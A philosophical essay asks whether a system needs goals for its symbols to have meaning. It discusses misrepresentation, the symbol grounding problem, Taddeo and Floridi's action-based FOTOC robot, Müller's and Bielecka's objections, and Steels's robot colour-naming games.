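# Does a system need goals to have semantics? Norms, reference and error

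## The question and the terms it needs

Words, maps, beliefs and instrument readings are about things and can be wrong about them, whereas a stone is not about anything. Philosophers use the word *semantics*, or *content*, for what a symbol or an internal state is about or means, and they have argued for decades over what a system needs in order to have it. Some think the system needs goals. On this view, a system can use a symbol rightly or wrongly only if it is trying to achieve something, and a symbol that nobody can use rightly or wrongly means nothing. Others think natural selection or the customs of a community can set the standard of right and wrong use, even if the system has no goals of its own. Still others think meaning does not involve norms at all.

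### A fuel gauge that is wrong

A car's fuel gauge reads three-quarters, but the tank is empty. A float in the tank should sink with the fuel and change the current that moves the needle, but it has jammed. Any driver would call the reading an error, but it is hard to say what makes it one. The needle obeys the same physical laws at three-quarters as it does at empty. A complete physical description of the gauge would include the needle's angle, the current and the float's position, but not the word "wrong".

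If the reading meant whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. Feser (2010) recounts a parallel case from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a faulty doorbell rings although nobody has pushed the button. Taken as a natural sign, the ringing shows only that current is flowing in the circuit, which is true. In the same way, the needle is an excellent sign of a jammed float. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives Dretske's definition: a signal R indicates a state of affairs C if and only if C in fact obtains and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. Nothing can indicate a falsehood in this sense. Müller makes the same distinction in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2007). Information, which is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, is always true, while a representation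 may be false.

The encyclopedia entry describes a problem for theories that ignore the difference. Suppose that a mental state represents cats if and only if the presence of a cat causes every occurrence of it. Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has now caused her belief, the theory must count it as the belief that there is a cat or a small fox, which is true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Applied to the gauge, it turns "three-quarters full" into "three-quarters full, or else the float has jammed", so the reading that left the driver at the roadside counts as true. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of concepts of representation across several sciences, finds the same problem in the least demanding concept, which defines a representation as a state that varies as a function of something else. Someone who wears prism glasses that turn the image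 upside down has experiences that still vary with the scene, so this concept gives no ground for calling them misrepresentations.

### Form, content and error

Some cars store the fuel level as a string of bits, whose form is easy to distinguish from its content. Müller (2025), in *Philosophy of AI*, uses the string 1010110, which by current conventions can stand for the letter V, the number 86, a shade of light grey or a shade of green. *Syntax* covers the forms of symbols and the rules for building and transforming them, regardless of meaning. In this example, it covers the pattern of ones and zeros and how the processor handles such patterns. Whether the string is about a letter or a fuel level is a question of *semantics*, and the pattern does not determine the answer.

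*Reference* is the relation between a symbol and the thing it picks out. The reading on a car's fuel gauge refers to the fuel in that car's tank, and the needle's position attributes a level to that fuel. Reference can also fail. If someone removes the gauge and lays it on a workbench with the needle at three-quarters, there is no tank for the reading to be about.

A representation's *correctness conditions* are the circumstances in which it is true or accurate. A gauge reading of three-quarters is accurate if and only if the tank is three-quarters full, within the instrument's tolerance. Words have correctness conditions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) gives the standard formula: if "green" means green for a speaker, then it is correct for that speaker to apply "green" to an object if and only if the object is green. Hardly anyone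 disputes this, but philosophers disagree about whether "correct" here implies any "ought".

*Misrepresentation* is representing something as it is not. *Malfunction* is a part's failure to do what it should do, whether or not the part represents anything. The jammed float produces both, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin malfunctions without misrepresenting anything. If the float jams at three-quarters and the driver then happens to fill the tank to exactly that level, the gauge is broken but its reading is true. On a steep hill, the fuel can run to one end of the tank, so a working gauge gives a false reading. Haugeland argued that biological theories of meaning cannot distinguish misrepresentation from malfunction. Toribio (2008) examines this charge in *Normativity*.

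A working gauge also shows that error depends on what people built the device for. According to NIST, the US standards agency, car makers design fuel indicators to give advance warning, so the needle reaches "Empty" before the tank runs dry. That reading is wrong if "Empty" means that there is no fuel, but correct if it means that the driver should fill up soon. Which meaning applies depends on the makers' intentions and the drivers' habits, not on the float or the wiring.

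So the gauge has only *derived meaning*, which it gets from its makers and users. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, wrote of artefacts in general that "our tools are extensions of our purposes". *Original meaning* is meaning that a system has in its own right, as people's thoughts presumably do. The dispute about goals concerns original meaning, since everyone agrees that a gauge with no goals can get derived meaning from people, who have goals.

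### Symbols that mean nothing to the machine

Searle's paper is best known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about whether a computer could have more than derived meaning. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols to other symbols by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. His answers eventually become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system, including the rules and scraps of paper, understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man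 could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that the narrow conclusion is that a programmed computer may appear to understand language without really doing so. The broader conclusion is aimed at the theory that human minds are themselves computer-like systems.

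Ten years later, Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, recast the worry as a problem that might be solved. Imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads to more Chinese symbols. Someone who already speaks a language might manage it, much as codebreakers decipher ancient scripts. Someone learning a *first* language this way would go from symbol to symbol without ever learning what any of them meant, which Harnad calls the merry-go-round. A purely symbolic program is in that second position. The *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to outside interpreters. Harnad proposed tying the elementary symbols to sensory representations that pick out categories, so that "horse" would rest on a learned ability to tell horses from everything else. *The Vector Grounding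 Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed only at symbolic AI, while Searle's argument also covers neural networks.

Searle thought the computer lacked the causal powers of a brain, and Harnad thought it lacked a connection to the world through the senses. Neither identified goals as what was missing. The argument for goals goes back to the fuel gauge and the idea of a standard that it fails to meet.

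### Norms and goals

A *norm* is a standard for what is right or wrong, or for what ought to be done. The encyclopedia entry on the normativity of meaning distinguishes several kinds, three of which matter for the dispute.

An *instrumental norm* holds only for someone with a certain aim. The entry uses an example from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright: "If you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it." Someone who is happy to leave the hut cold can ignore this without making a mistake. A *prescriptive norm* requires, forbids or permits something whatever the person's aims. Drivers ought to stop at a red light even if they would rather not. Many philosophers add that a prescription makes sense only where a person can either comply with it or violate it.

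A *constitutive rule* is a rule without which an activity would not exist. Without rules like soccer's, people could still kick a ball into a netted box, but that would not count as scoring. Searle's formula for these rules is "in C, doing X counts as doing Y". According to the entry, this is too narrow, because some constitutive rules are plain prohibitions, such as ice hockey's ban on spearing an opponent with the stick.

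People who write about biology also use "norm" in a weaker sense. Philosophers who derive content from biological functions hold that to say a heart is not working as it should is to describe the heart and its history. They say that nothing follows about what anyone ought to do.

A *goal* is an end state that the system itself pursues, adjusting its behaviour when it falls short. A thirsty animal has the goal of finding water, and it will try another route if a fence blocks its way. A *selected function* is the effect for which evolution, learning or a designer selected a part, and it need not be anyone's goal. The heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart is not pursuing anything. The fuel gauge also has a function, since engineers chose its float and needle because together they show the fuel level. When the float jams, the gauge fails to perform that function, but it does nothing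 to correct the failure, so it has no goal.

A system is *outcome-directed* if its behaviour tends to produce certain outcomes, regardless of what happens inside it. The term comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, published in April 2026. Some accounts require only outcome-directedness for an AI system to be an agent, meaning a system that acts for goals of its own. Shea reserves "goal-directedness" for accounts on which real internal representations drive the behaviour. A thermostat that turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above it is outcome-directed, because it brings the temperature back up after an open window cools the room. Yet, as Harnad observes, the rule it seems to follow is nowhere explicitly represented inside it.

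On Shea's usage, a system can have a goal only by representing it. Goals then presuppose content, so explaining meaning in terms of goals is circular. Anyone who drops the requirement avoids this problem but has to either explain why a thermostat has no goals or accept that it has them.

### From error to goals

With these terms in place, the argument that semantics requires goals takes four steps:

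1. A system has semantics only if it can use its symbols correctly or incorrectly.
2. There is correct and incorrect use only where there are norms.
3. There are norms only where there are goals.
4. So a system has semantics only if it has goals.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Dretske gave a reason to accept the first premise in a passage that Egan quotes in *How to think about mental content*. He wrote that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has anything close to meaning when it gets them right.

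Two ambiguities could make the argument look better than it is. The first is about whose goals count. A fuel gauge meets or misses a standard because drivers have goals, and if that were enough, the conclusion would be true of gauges but uninteresting. The norms must hold for the system that has the meaning, and the goals must be its own. The second ambiguity is in the word "norm". An instrumental norm obviously needs a goal, because it holds only for someone who has one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity says that norms essential to meaning would have to be *non*-instrumental, and it is much less obvious that those need goals. If the second premise is about one sort of norm and the third about the other, the conclusion doesn't follow.

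Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, defends the whole chain, arguing that a system without goals is not trying to do anything and so cannot succeed or fail. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi in effect reject the first premise, since they let a robot's symbols get their first meaning from the internal states that accompany its actions, whatever those actions are for. Anti-normativists reject the second premise. They hold that correctness conditions only sort uses of a word into true and false and do not imply how anyone ought to use it.

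The third premise has the most critics. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from selected functions, denies it and replaces goals with natural selection or learning. Other accounts, including *The normativity problem*, place the norms in the shared practices of human communities, so the norms do not depend on the goals of a single system. Theories of self-maintenance try to repair the premise by finding a natural source for both goals and norms in a living thing's need to keep itself going. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise it in *Intro to the Symposium*, Kevin Mitchell's proposal likewise ties meaning to what is good or bad for an organism's continued existence.

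Another worry is that if the rules of a purely formal system are already norms, as Müller suggests, then by the third premise even a system with syntax but no semantics would need goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, the conclusion could be true and still not help us find out which systems have semantics.

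## Meaning from interaction without goals: Taddeo and Floridi's robot

Anyone who explains meaning in terms of goals has to say where the goals come from. If a system can have a goal only by representing it, the explanation is circular. If an engineer supplies the goal, the meaning may be the engineer's rather than the system's. Taddeo and Floridi (2007), in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, try to avoid both problems by leaving goals out of the first stage of meaning. They describe a robot whose symbols get their meanings from what the robot does, whatever its reason for doing it. They use "praxical" to describe interactions with the environment through which an agent gets information.

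### The Z condition

The robot has to satisfy a requirement from an earlier paper. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, argued that any solution must meet the *zero semantic commitment condition*, or Z condition, which has three parts:

- The agent must not start out with semantic resources already installed (no "innatism").
- Nobody who already understands symbols may load semantic resources into the agent from outside (no "externalism").
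- The agent may have resources of its own, such as sensors, motors, memory and algorithms, as long as these are not already semantic.

Taddeo and Floridi impose the condition because solving the grounding problem means explaining how a system can get from no meaning to some meaning. Suppose an engineer gives a robot a table that pairs each symbol with a kind of object. The robot might fetch the right object every time, but the engineer supplied the pairings, so its success doesn't explain how a symbol comes to mean something to the robot. A proposal that starts with even a little meaning has the same gap, because it doesn't explain the meaning it started with. Taddeo and Floridi accept that such robots may work perfectly well, but they object that the robots don't ground their symbols autonomously and so leave the original question open.

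Much then depends on which resources count as semantic. A wheel and a light sensor clearly don't, but a built-in goal is harder to classify.

### Eight rejected proposals

In their 2005 paper, Taddeo and Floridi applied the condition to eight proposals and rejected all of them. In several cases, they traced the categories back to a person. Harnad's proposal, which ties elementary symbols to learned perceptual categories, relies on neural networks to find what the members of a category have in common. If a trainer corrects the networks' answers, the categories come from the trainer. Without a trainer, a designer still has to build in biases and feature detectors, and someone has to check whether the resulting groups make sense. Davidsson's learning system needed either descriptions that a programmer had selected or examples that a teacher had already classified. Rosenstein and Cohen's robot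 plotted its distance from objects against time and grouped similar curves into categories such as "chase" and "escape", but the coordinate system and the conventions for reading it came from outside the robot.

Two proposals relied on communication. Billard and Dautenhahn simulated nine agents, one of which knew the whole vocabulary from the start and taught it to the other eight. The simulation does not explain how the teacher learned it. Vogt's robots played a guess game, in which one robot names an object and the other tries to find it. Taddeo and Floridi replied that the game can spread meanings between robots but cannot create them. Adding more people who have only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary would not help any of them learn Chinese.

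The other three proposals relied on purposes. Mayo proposed that a robot should sort its data into categories according to the task at hand, which presupposes that it understands what things are for. Varshavskaya worked with Kismet, a robotic head at MIT with built-in "drives" that it acted to keep within certain bounds. A trainer would show Kismet a green object, say "green", hide the object and bring it back only if Kismet made a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi considered this not very different from uploading a table, because the trainer had set up the link between word and object.

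Sun's proposal came closest to making goals the source of meaning, since objects would get their meaning from how the robot used them to reach its goals. Sun's program CLARION learned by trial and error which actions led to a goal, but the programmer had set the goal, the criterion for success and the rewards. Sun suggested that evolution could supply the robot's purposes instead. Taddeo and Floridi replied that artificial evolution also depends on the programmer, who writes the fitness formula that determines which agents survive.

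Taddeo and Floridi treat a goal as outside help if somebody else chose it. Anyone who accepts this can either explain how a robot could acquire its own goals or find a source of meaning that does not need goals. They chose the second option.

### FOTOC's two machines

Taddeo and Floridi call their theory *action-based semantics*. A robot's internal state changes with its actions, so it is in one state when it turns left and another when it drives straight on. They propose that, at the start, the meaning of a symbol is the internal state that goes with an action. The robot needs no teaching or understanding to enter that state, so the state doesn't count as a forbidden semantic resource. They think it can serve as a meaning because it is reliably linked to something the robot does in the world. Harnad also gives action a central place, and in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol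 Grounding* (2025) he still holds that grounding requires sensorimotor capacity, especially motor capacity.

Their example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory with a light sensor on each side. It has two parts, which they call machines.

Machine 1 deals with the environment. Each interaction *e*, such as a turn or the detection of a dark spot, puts it in a state *S*:

S = f(e)

Different interactions can put Machine 1 in the same state because it registers the world only at a fixed degree of detail, its "level of abstraction". For example, all dark places put it in the same state, however dark they are.

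Machine 2 has no direct contact with the environment. It takes Machine 1's states as input and converts each into a less specific one, because its own level of abstraction is coarser. The state that goes with "turn left by 32°" becomes one that goes with "turn left". Machine 2 then takes a symbol from its stock and pairs it with the converted state. The choice is arbitrary, since nothing about the symbol's shape has to do with turning. But it is not random, since robots of the same type will pair similar symbols with similar states. The symbol therefore depends on the original interaction through two functions:

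Sym = g(f(e))

Two rules keep the pairings consistent. Under the *storing rule*, Machine 2 records each symbol together with its state. Under the *performing rule*, it checks its memory whenever a new state arrives. If it finds a state it cannot distinguish from the new one, it reproduces the symbol stored with that state. Otherwise, it takes a new symbol and never uses it for a different state.

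Now suppose that Machine 2 is too coarse even to distinguish left from right, although it can distinguish turning from keeping straight. With A and B as its first two symbols, a short run might go like this:

| What FOTOC does | State of Machine 1 | State after conversion | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left by 32° | Left, 32° | Change of direction | A, newly chosen |
| Turns right by 15° | Right, 15° | Change of direction | A, from memory |
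| Drives straight on | Straight | No change of direction | B, newly chosen |

An observer can translate A as "turning". FOTOC has acquired this general symbol without comparing left and right turns and noticing what they share. Both kinds of turn get the same symbol only because Machine 2 cannot distinguish them. Taddeo and Floridi compare this to how sunflowers respond to blue light. A sunflower still turns under a blue filter but not under a red one, so a botanist might say that the plant abstracts the colour blue from the light. Taddeo and Floridi consider this description harmless as long as nobody takes it literally.

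Taddeo and Floridi expect critics to object that the robot's design already contains semantics. One objection is that the conversion from fine to coarse states follows a semantic criterion. They reply that the conversion is a mechanical process, fixed by the robot's construction, which responds to the form of a state and not to the action behind it. Another objection is that storing pairs in memory requires a way to tell which ones are worth keeping. They reply that Machine 2 does not distinguish relevant pairs from irrelevant ones. A designer might add a numerical threshold, but no category would guide the storage.

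The first reply is hard to reconcile with Taddeo and Floridi's objection to Harnad that a network which sorts its data without a trainer still depends on built-in biases. FOTOC's levels of abstraction are built-in biases too. Machine 2 produces "turning" because its construction merges left and right, and a different construction would have produced different categories. Taddeo and Floridi can answer that nobody requires FOTOC's categories to match a person's, whereas someone checks the network's output against human categories. They also say that the conversion may be assumed to have evolved, as it did in bacteria. That is a real difference, but the case for the robot then depends on an evolutionary history they have yet to describe.

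### Leaving purpose out

Taddeo and Floridi describe the first stage of meaning as "teleologically free", which means neutral with respect to any purpose. They concede that an artificial agent usually acts to achieve some goal. FOTOC might turn left to avoid a chair or to reach a ball. But the turn puts Machine 1 in the same state either way, and Machine 2 pairs that state with the same symbol. The symbol's meaning comes from the turn, not from the command or goal behind it, even if the goal was to turn left.

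A critic could object that the robot's goal already presupposes meaning, because the robot has to represent a goal in order to pursue it. Taddeo and Floridi respond with the example of a sunflower, which follows the sun because motor cells in flexible parts of the plant pump potassium ions into nearby tissue and so change the water pressure there. If biochemistry can produce goal-oriented behaviour like this without any semantic resources, then a robot can also have goal-oriented behaviour without breaching the Z condition. In Shea's terms, the sunflower is outcome-directed, and nothing inside it has to represent the outcome. The comparison supports the claim that such behaviour need not presuppose meaning, but the rest of the theory still has to show that meaning is possible without such behaviour.

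Taddeo and Floridi go further and say that even if FOTOC acts randomly or incorrectly, the action still supplies the symbol's meaning. Suppose a technician has crossed two wires, so a command to turn right makes FOTOC turn left. The left turn produces the state that gives the symbol its meaning. The robot has made an error by the technician's standards, but that error does not make the symbol's meaning wrong.

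This makes the theory independent of goals, but it also makes it hard to see how a symbol could be wrong. If a fault in FOTOC's memory made Machine 2 produce B, its symbol for driving straight on, during a turn, an engineer would call this a malfunction. But to call it a *misuse* of B, one needs a reason to say that B still means driving straight on, rather than that it now covers some turns as well. The pairing alone doesn't provide that reason. This is the same disjunction problem that arose for the fuel gauge. Someone who accepts Dretske's view that meaning requires the capacity to get things wrong will say that FOTOC's symbols don't mean anything yet.

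Taddeo and Floridi claim only a "minimal and simple semantics" for the first stage and say that it is not truth-functional. Floridi later calls the states "proto-meanings" in a passage of his 2011 book that Müller quotes. A defender of the theory could therefore say that aboutness comes first, and that truth and error come later with more complex abilities. The first premise of the argument for goals would then be false, because a symbol could have primitive content before it had any correct or incorrect uses.

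### Why it is not meaning as use

The theory resembles an older, more famous one by Ludwig Wittgenstein, who in his later work treated language as a form of social activity and linked a word's meaning to its use. In his example, a bricklayer calls out "slab" and his co-worker brings him one. The meaning of "slab" may seem to be an action here too.

Taddeo and Floridi need to resist the comparison, because the bricklayer and his co-worker already share a language and a purpose. If FOTOC's meanings arose in this way, the robot would depend on semantic resources and breach the Z condition. Taddeo and Floridi point out that for Wittgenstein the meaning of "slab" lies in how the word gets a reaction from someone else, while for them meaning is an internal state of a single agent. The bricklayers' use of the word also rests on training and agreement, and it can be more or less successful. FOTOC's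 first pairing follows directly from its own action, before it has met another robot. Explaining meaning by use would also bring back the purposes they want to exclude, because use is always *for* something.

They also argue that although a community of competent speakers can teach newcomers, the community must have begun with individuals who could ground at least some symbols, however crudely. Communication can then build on those symbols. Philosophers who derive norms from social practice would dispute this, since they think an individual's use of a symbol cannot be correct before such a practice exists.

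### Hebb's rule and an evolving population

The account so far takes the performing rule as given. Critics could object that a robot that learns to use its symbols consistently or successfully must already have some idea of what successful use is. Taddeo and Floridi answer by describing how the rule might develop over generations.

Taddeo and Floridi begin with simpler robots, whose second machines do not remove a symbol from the stock after using it. Such a machine might pair the same symbol with several states, or the same state with several symbols. By chance, some pairings will occur more often than others. They then invoke Hebb's rule, under which a connection grows stronger with use. The most frequent pairings become more frequent still, until a given state reliably brings up a given symbol. The robot then behaves as the performing rule requires, although nobody has programmed that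 rule into it.

Hebb's rule could be an outside standard, since it pushes the robots towards stable pairings. Taddeo and Floridi respond to this objection with ELSA, the Evolutionary Local Selection Algorithm. Many evolutionary algorithms rank the whole population by a single measure and let the best reproduce. In ELSA, an agent's fitness depends on its niche, the part of the environment where it lives. The environment gives agents an energy bonus for each feature they develop, in proportion to how well the feature works there and how much energy is left. Agents in the same niche that develop the same feature share the bonus. Agents therefore do better where they have fewer competitors, and the population stays diverse instead of converging on one solution.

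Suppose that agents that follow Hebb's rule have an energy advantage in some niches. Those agents will form stable pairings and survive. Taddeo and Floridi hold that no programmer or competent speaker has supervised them, and that they have only adapted to whatever bias their environment contained. Since many kinds of agents face the same basic pressures, similar meanings should tend to evolve in different populations.

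The defence is vulnerable to an objection that Taddeo and Floridi made in 2005, when they rejected Sun's appeal to evolution because a programmer chooses the environment and the fitness formula. Someone who runs ELSA also chooses an environment and decides which features earn energy. Making selection local removes the central ranking but not that choice. The argument works better as a claim about nature, where nobody makes these choices. But then natural selection determines which pairings last, and Taddeo and Floridi write of agents that obtain the "right" associations, putting the word in quotation marks. A defender of teleosemantics would remove the quotation marks, because on that view selection supplies the missing standard of correctness.

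Taddeo and Floridi describe a design and point to a Lego robot with similar skills, but they do not report building FOTOC or evolving a population of such robots. They call the Hebb and ELSA scenario "only a general framework" and say that it is enough for their purposes if robots *could* learn the performing rule in this way. ELSA itself has been implemented and tested. In *Efficient and Scalable Pareto Optimization by Evolutionary Local Selection Algorithms*, Menczer, Degeratu and Street tried it on a graph search and on two problems that required trade-offs between objectives, and it significantly outperformed other well-known evolutionary algorithms. Those experiments show that local selection is good at finding varied solutions, but they did not involve symbols that anything had to understand.

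### From private states to shared words

A robot that merges left and right can no longer name a left turn, and further merging could reduce its vocabulary to something like "moving". Taddeo and Floridi expect communication to limit this. They imagine a population in which some robots form general symbols and others form specific ones. The robots must eat and must hide from three kinds of predator. When one robot produces a symbol, another responds by opening its mouth or by hiding. Robots that respond appropriately tend to survive, and they learn to associate the symbol they received with their own internal state. Over generations, the population develops a shared vocabulary that is as general or specific as survival requires.

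Taddeo and Floridi rejected this same guess game as a solution when Vogt proposed it. They can use it here without contradiction because they introduce it only after each robot has grounded its own symbols. But the vocabulary now depends on responses that help or harm the robot, so whether a response is appropriate matters at this stage, though it didn't in the first.

Floridi (2014) later stated the theory's limits more precisely in *Perception and Testimony as Data Providers*. In his example, Alice sees a yellow light flashing on her dishwasher. Action-based semantics can explain how the light puts her in a certain state, so that she sees "yellowly", as he puts it. It cannot explain how the light means that the dishwasher is running out of salt, because that meaning is conventional. The distinction comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who separated natural from non-natural meaning.

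Floridi also argues that more processing of the same signals will not bridge the gap, and supports this with a theorem from information theory. Let X, Y and Z be a chain in which Z depends on X only through Y. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The data processing theorem states that

I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)

so a further stage of processing can never add information about the original source. The theorem is sound, but it gives his conclusion only weak support. It limits how much Z can reveal about X, and does not address what a convention could make Z mean. Floridi himself says in the same paper that quantitative theories of information are not meant to deal with semantics.

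Floridi's own explanation is that people *repurpose* natural signals for new goals, including communication. A piece of cloth becomes a flag, and a yellow light becomes a request for salt. Alice can misread the light, for instance by concluding that the dishwasher is short of water. Her competing interpretations survive if they suit her purposes and help her deal with the world. So in Floridi's fuller account, ordinary words depend on goals, and he claims to do without goals only in the first, natural stage. Müller objects that even this stage needs goals, since without them the robot is in no better position than the sunflower.

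## Müller's argument that without goals nothing succeeds or fails

Müller's case against the robot fills only a few paragraphs of a six-page paper, and he mixes its premises with remarks on other matters. Put in order, they follow the four steps from error to goals, with success and failure added:

1. A system has semantics only if it can use its symbols rightly or wrongly and can succeed or fail in referring.
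2. Both of these require norms.
3. A system without goals is not trying to do anything. Nothing is better or worse for it, so nothing it does succeeds or fails.
4. So a system without goals has no semantics.

Müller gives the first two premises in a single sentence and the third in a separate passage about the robot. He writes that some living things have goals "and thus normativity", which infers norms from goals. His argument depends on the converse, that norms require goals, which he never writes but reaches through the word "success". If referring is something at which a system can succeed, and only a system with goals can succeed at anything, then only a system with goals can refer.

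Müller holds that goals are necessary for semantics but not sufficient. In his view most living things, including plants and protozoa, have goals but no semantics, so proving that a robot had goals would not prove that its symbols meant anything. He does not rule out machines with meaningful symbols. He lists five questions that people call grounding problems and thinks that two of them can be solved, though not by philosophers. One is how a species could develop semantics, and the other is how to build a system with meaning from a computer with sensors and motors. He thinks nobody can get meaningful symbols from a system with no goals, whether innate or external, which is more or less what Taddeo and Floridi set out to do.

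### The dilemma for the robot

Taddeo and Floridi rejected several rival robots because something built into them, such as Kismet's drives, or someone outside them, such as a teacher, marked certain results as successes. Müller agrees with these rejections. A theorist who says that one result is better than another has moved from describing to prescribing, and has to say where the prescription comes from.

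Müller then applies the same test to FOTOC. If FOTOC is an agent, it has goals, and by the standard used against Kismet it violates the Z condition. If it has no goals, it merely interacts with its surroundings and has no more semantic resources than a sunflower, which Floridi himself says has none. Müller asks under what conditions such a device would pair a symbol with an action, and what would make the result a symbol.

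Müller's remarks about plants weaken the first half of the dilemma. The Z condition forbids *semantic* resources. If a plant can have goals without any semantics, then a goal is not itself a semantic resource, and FOTOC could have plant-like goals without violating the condition. Taddeo and Floridi come close to saying this when they use the sunflower to show that goal-oriented behaviour can evolve from biochemistry. But with this reply they would lose part of their case against Kismet, whose drives seem no more semantic than a plant's. They would have to base that case on the trainer who linked the words to the objects.

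The second half also needs correcting. If plants have goals, a robot without any lacks something that a sunflower has. The comparison is still a challenge, because nobody in this dispute thinks that a sunflower means anything by turning. But FOTOC has a memory full of symbols, which the sunflower lacks, and that might make a difference.

### Symbols that cannot misrepresent

The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka argued in 2015 that the symbols of the robot FOTOC cannot misrepresent anything, so they are useless to the robot and it is unclear why it should ground them. Her objection does not depend on any view about goals. *The Vector Grounding Problem* similarly requires theories of content for neural networks to explain how error and misrepresentation are possible.

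A symbol that can't be wrong is useless, because any symbol we rely on can mislead us. A driver reads the fuel gauge instead of opening the tank, so a wrong reading can mislead the driver. FOTOC does not rely on its symbols for anything. Taddeo and Floridi say that the second machine acts on the first, but they describe nothing that the first machine does differently because of a symbol. When FOTOC turns, A comes up and goes into memory, but FOTOC would turn just the same if A never came up.

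### What selection adds

That complaint is fair for a single robot, but Taddeo and Floridi also describe a population under selection, where the symbols might acquire both a use and the possibility of error.

In the first part of their scenario, the environment gives extra energy to robots that form stable pairings. A faulty robot that produces B during a turn departs from the consistency that kept its ancestors alive, so an observer can call this a malfunction without mentioning anyone's goals. But the environment rewards *any* stable pairing. A robot that produced A whenever it turned and also whenever its battery ran low would get the same bonus. This kind of selection therefore removes inconsistency but doesn't determine what A is about.

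Bielecka's objection has much less force against the second part, with the predators. A robot that hears a symbol and opens its mouth when it should have hidden may die, and one that hides when there is no predator misses a meal. The symbols therefore matter to the robots, and a false alarm looks a lot like misrepresentation. The symbols' meanings are still rather loose, though. When a robot with one general symbol for all predator attacks signals to a robot that distinguishes the three predators, the hearer has to link the symbol to one of its own attack states, and Taddeo and Floridi say that it does not matter which. A hearer that links the signal to predator α when β is coming will still hide and survive, so the exchange counts as a success even though the symbol is linked to different things in the two robots.

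Müller's objection holds up better when the scenario changes. Taddeo and Floridi say the kind of learning that Hebb's rule produces is the most common way organisms learn "to achieve a goal", and the signal that drives it depends on how efficient a pairing is. Müller can ask what makes one pairing more efficient than another. If it is the robot's goal of staying alive, the account depends on goals again, and if it is a programmer's decision about where the energy goes, the standard comes from outside the robot.

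I think the best reply open to Taddeo and Floridi is to accept neither answer.

Natural selection can favour a pairing without anyone, the robot included, having a goal. The standard is then a selected function, so a symbol goes wrong when it fails to do what earlier uses of it did to help the robots survive. On this reply, the internal states of the first stage are only raw material, which fits Taddeo and Floridi's description of them as "non-semantic yet semantic-inducing resources". Semantics begins when selection gives the symbols a function. A symbol with a function can fail to perform it, which answers Bielecka, and it can fail without anyone having a goal, which contradicts Müller's third premise. The reply also meets Müller's worry that evolution works through innate endowments, which the Z condition seems to exclude, because a robot may inherit a rule for pairing symbols with states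 without inheriting any meanings.

This reply conflicts with important parts of the theory. Taddeo and Floridi maintain that their robots solve the grounding problem before they start to communicate, whereas the reply puts the solution later. Floridi also wrote in 2011, in a passage that Müller quotes, that the theory presupposes no teleosemantics "of any sort". He could answer that the theory still doesn't presuppose it, since the functions would result from the process. Even so, what a symbol is *for* would now help to determine what it means, which the theory began by denying.

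### Steels's guessing game

Taddeo and Floridi only imagined their population, but other researchers have built machines that develop a vocabulary together. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, argued that such machines have solved the problem. He wanted robots to produce their own categories and words. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could obey an order to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner, but it did not meet this standard because its designers had programmed the links between words and things. Robots that learn from labelled examples do not meet it either, because they depend on the people who choose the examples.

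In his colour guessing game, two robots walk up to a table with colour samples. One, chosen at random, is the speaker. It picks a sample, finds a category that fits only that sample, and utters its word for the category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima". The hearer looks up the word in its memory and points to the sample that fits. The game succeeds if this is the sample the speaker picked. If not, the speaker points to the right one and the hearer adjusts its memory.

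The detailed figures come from a computer simulation in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005). Ten agents played the game with measurements of the light reflected by 1,269 standard colour chips, four chips at a time. Each link between a word and a category started with a strength of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A successful game added 0.1 to the link and took 0.1 from its competitors, and a failed game took 0.1 from the link. The success rate rose to about 90%, compared with 25% for a hearer choosing at random. Some of the remaining failures involved chips on the border between two categories, where the agents disagreed much as people do about borderline colours. Steels describes the agents in these experiments as reaching "almost total success".

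Playing the guessing game also brought the agents' categories closer together. Steels and Belpaeme measured how far agents' categories diverged, with zero for identical sets. Divergence within a population was between 9.2 and 9.9 for agents that learned to sort colours without communicating, and between 0.3 and 0.6 for agents that played the game. Separate populations of game players still differed by 3.8 to 6.1. The chips and the agents' colour vision did not determine a single set of categories, so the same use of a word could succeed in one population and fail in another.

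Steels says that meaning needs a task as well as interaction, and he defines a language game as an interaction between agents with a "cooperative goal". *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents*, a report on earlier robot experiments, likewise makes the kind of game depend on what the agents want to achieve. Steels and Müller therefore agree that goals matter but disagree about whether these robots have any.

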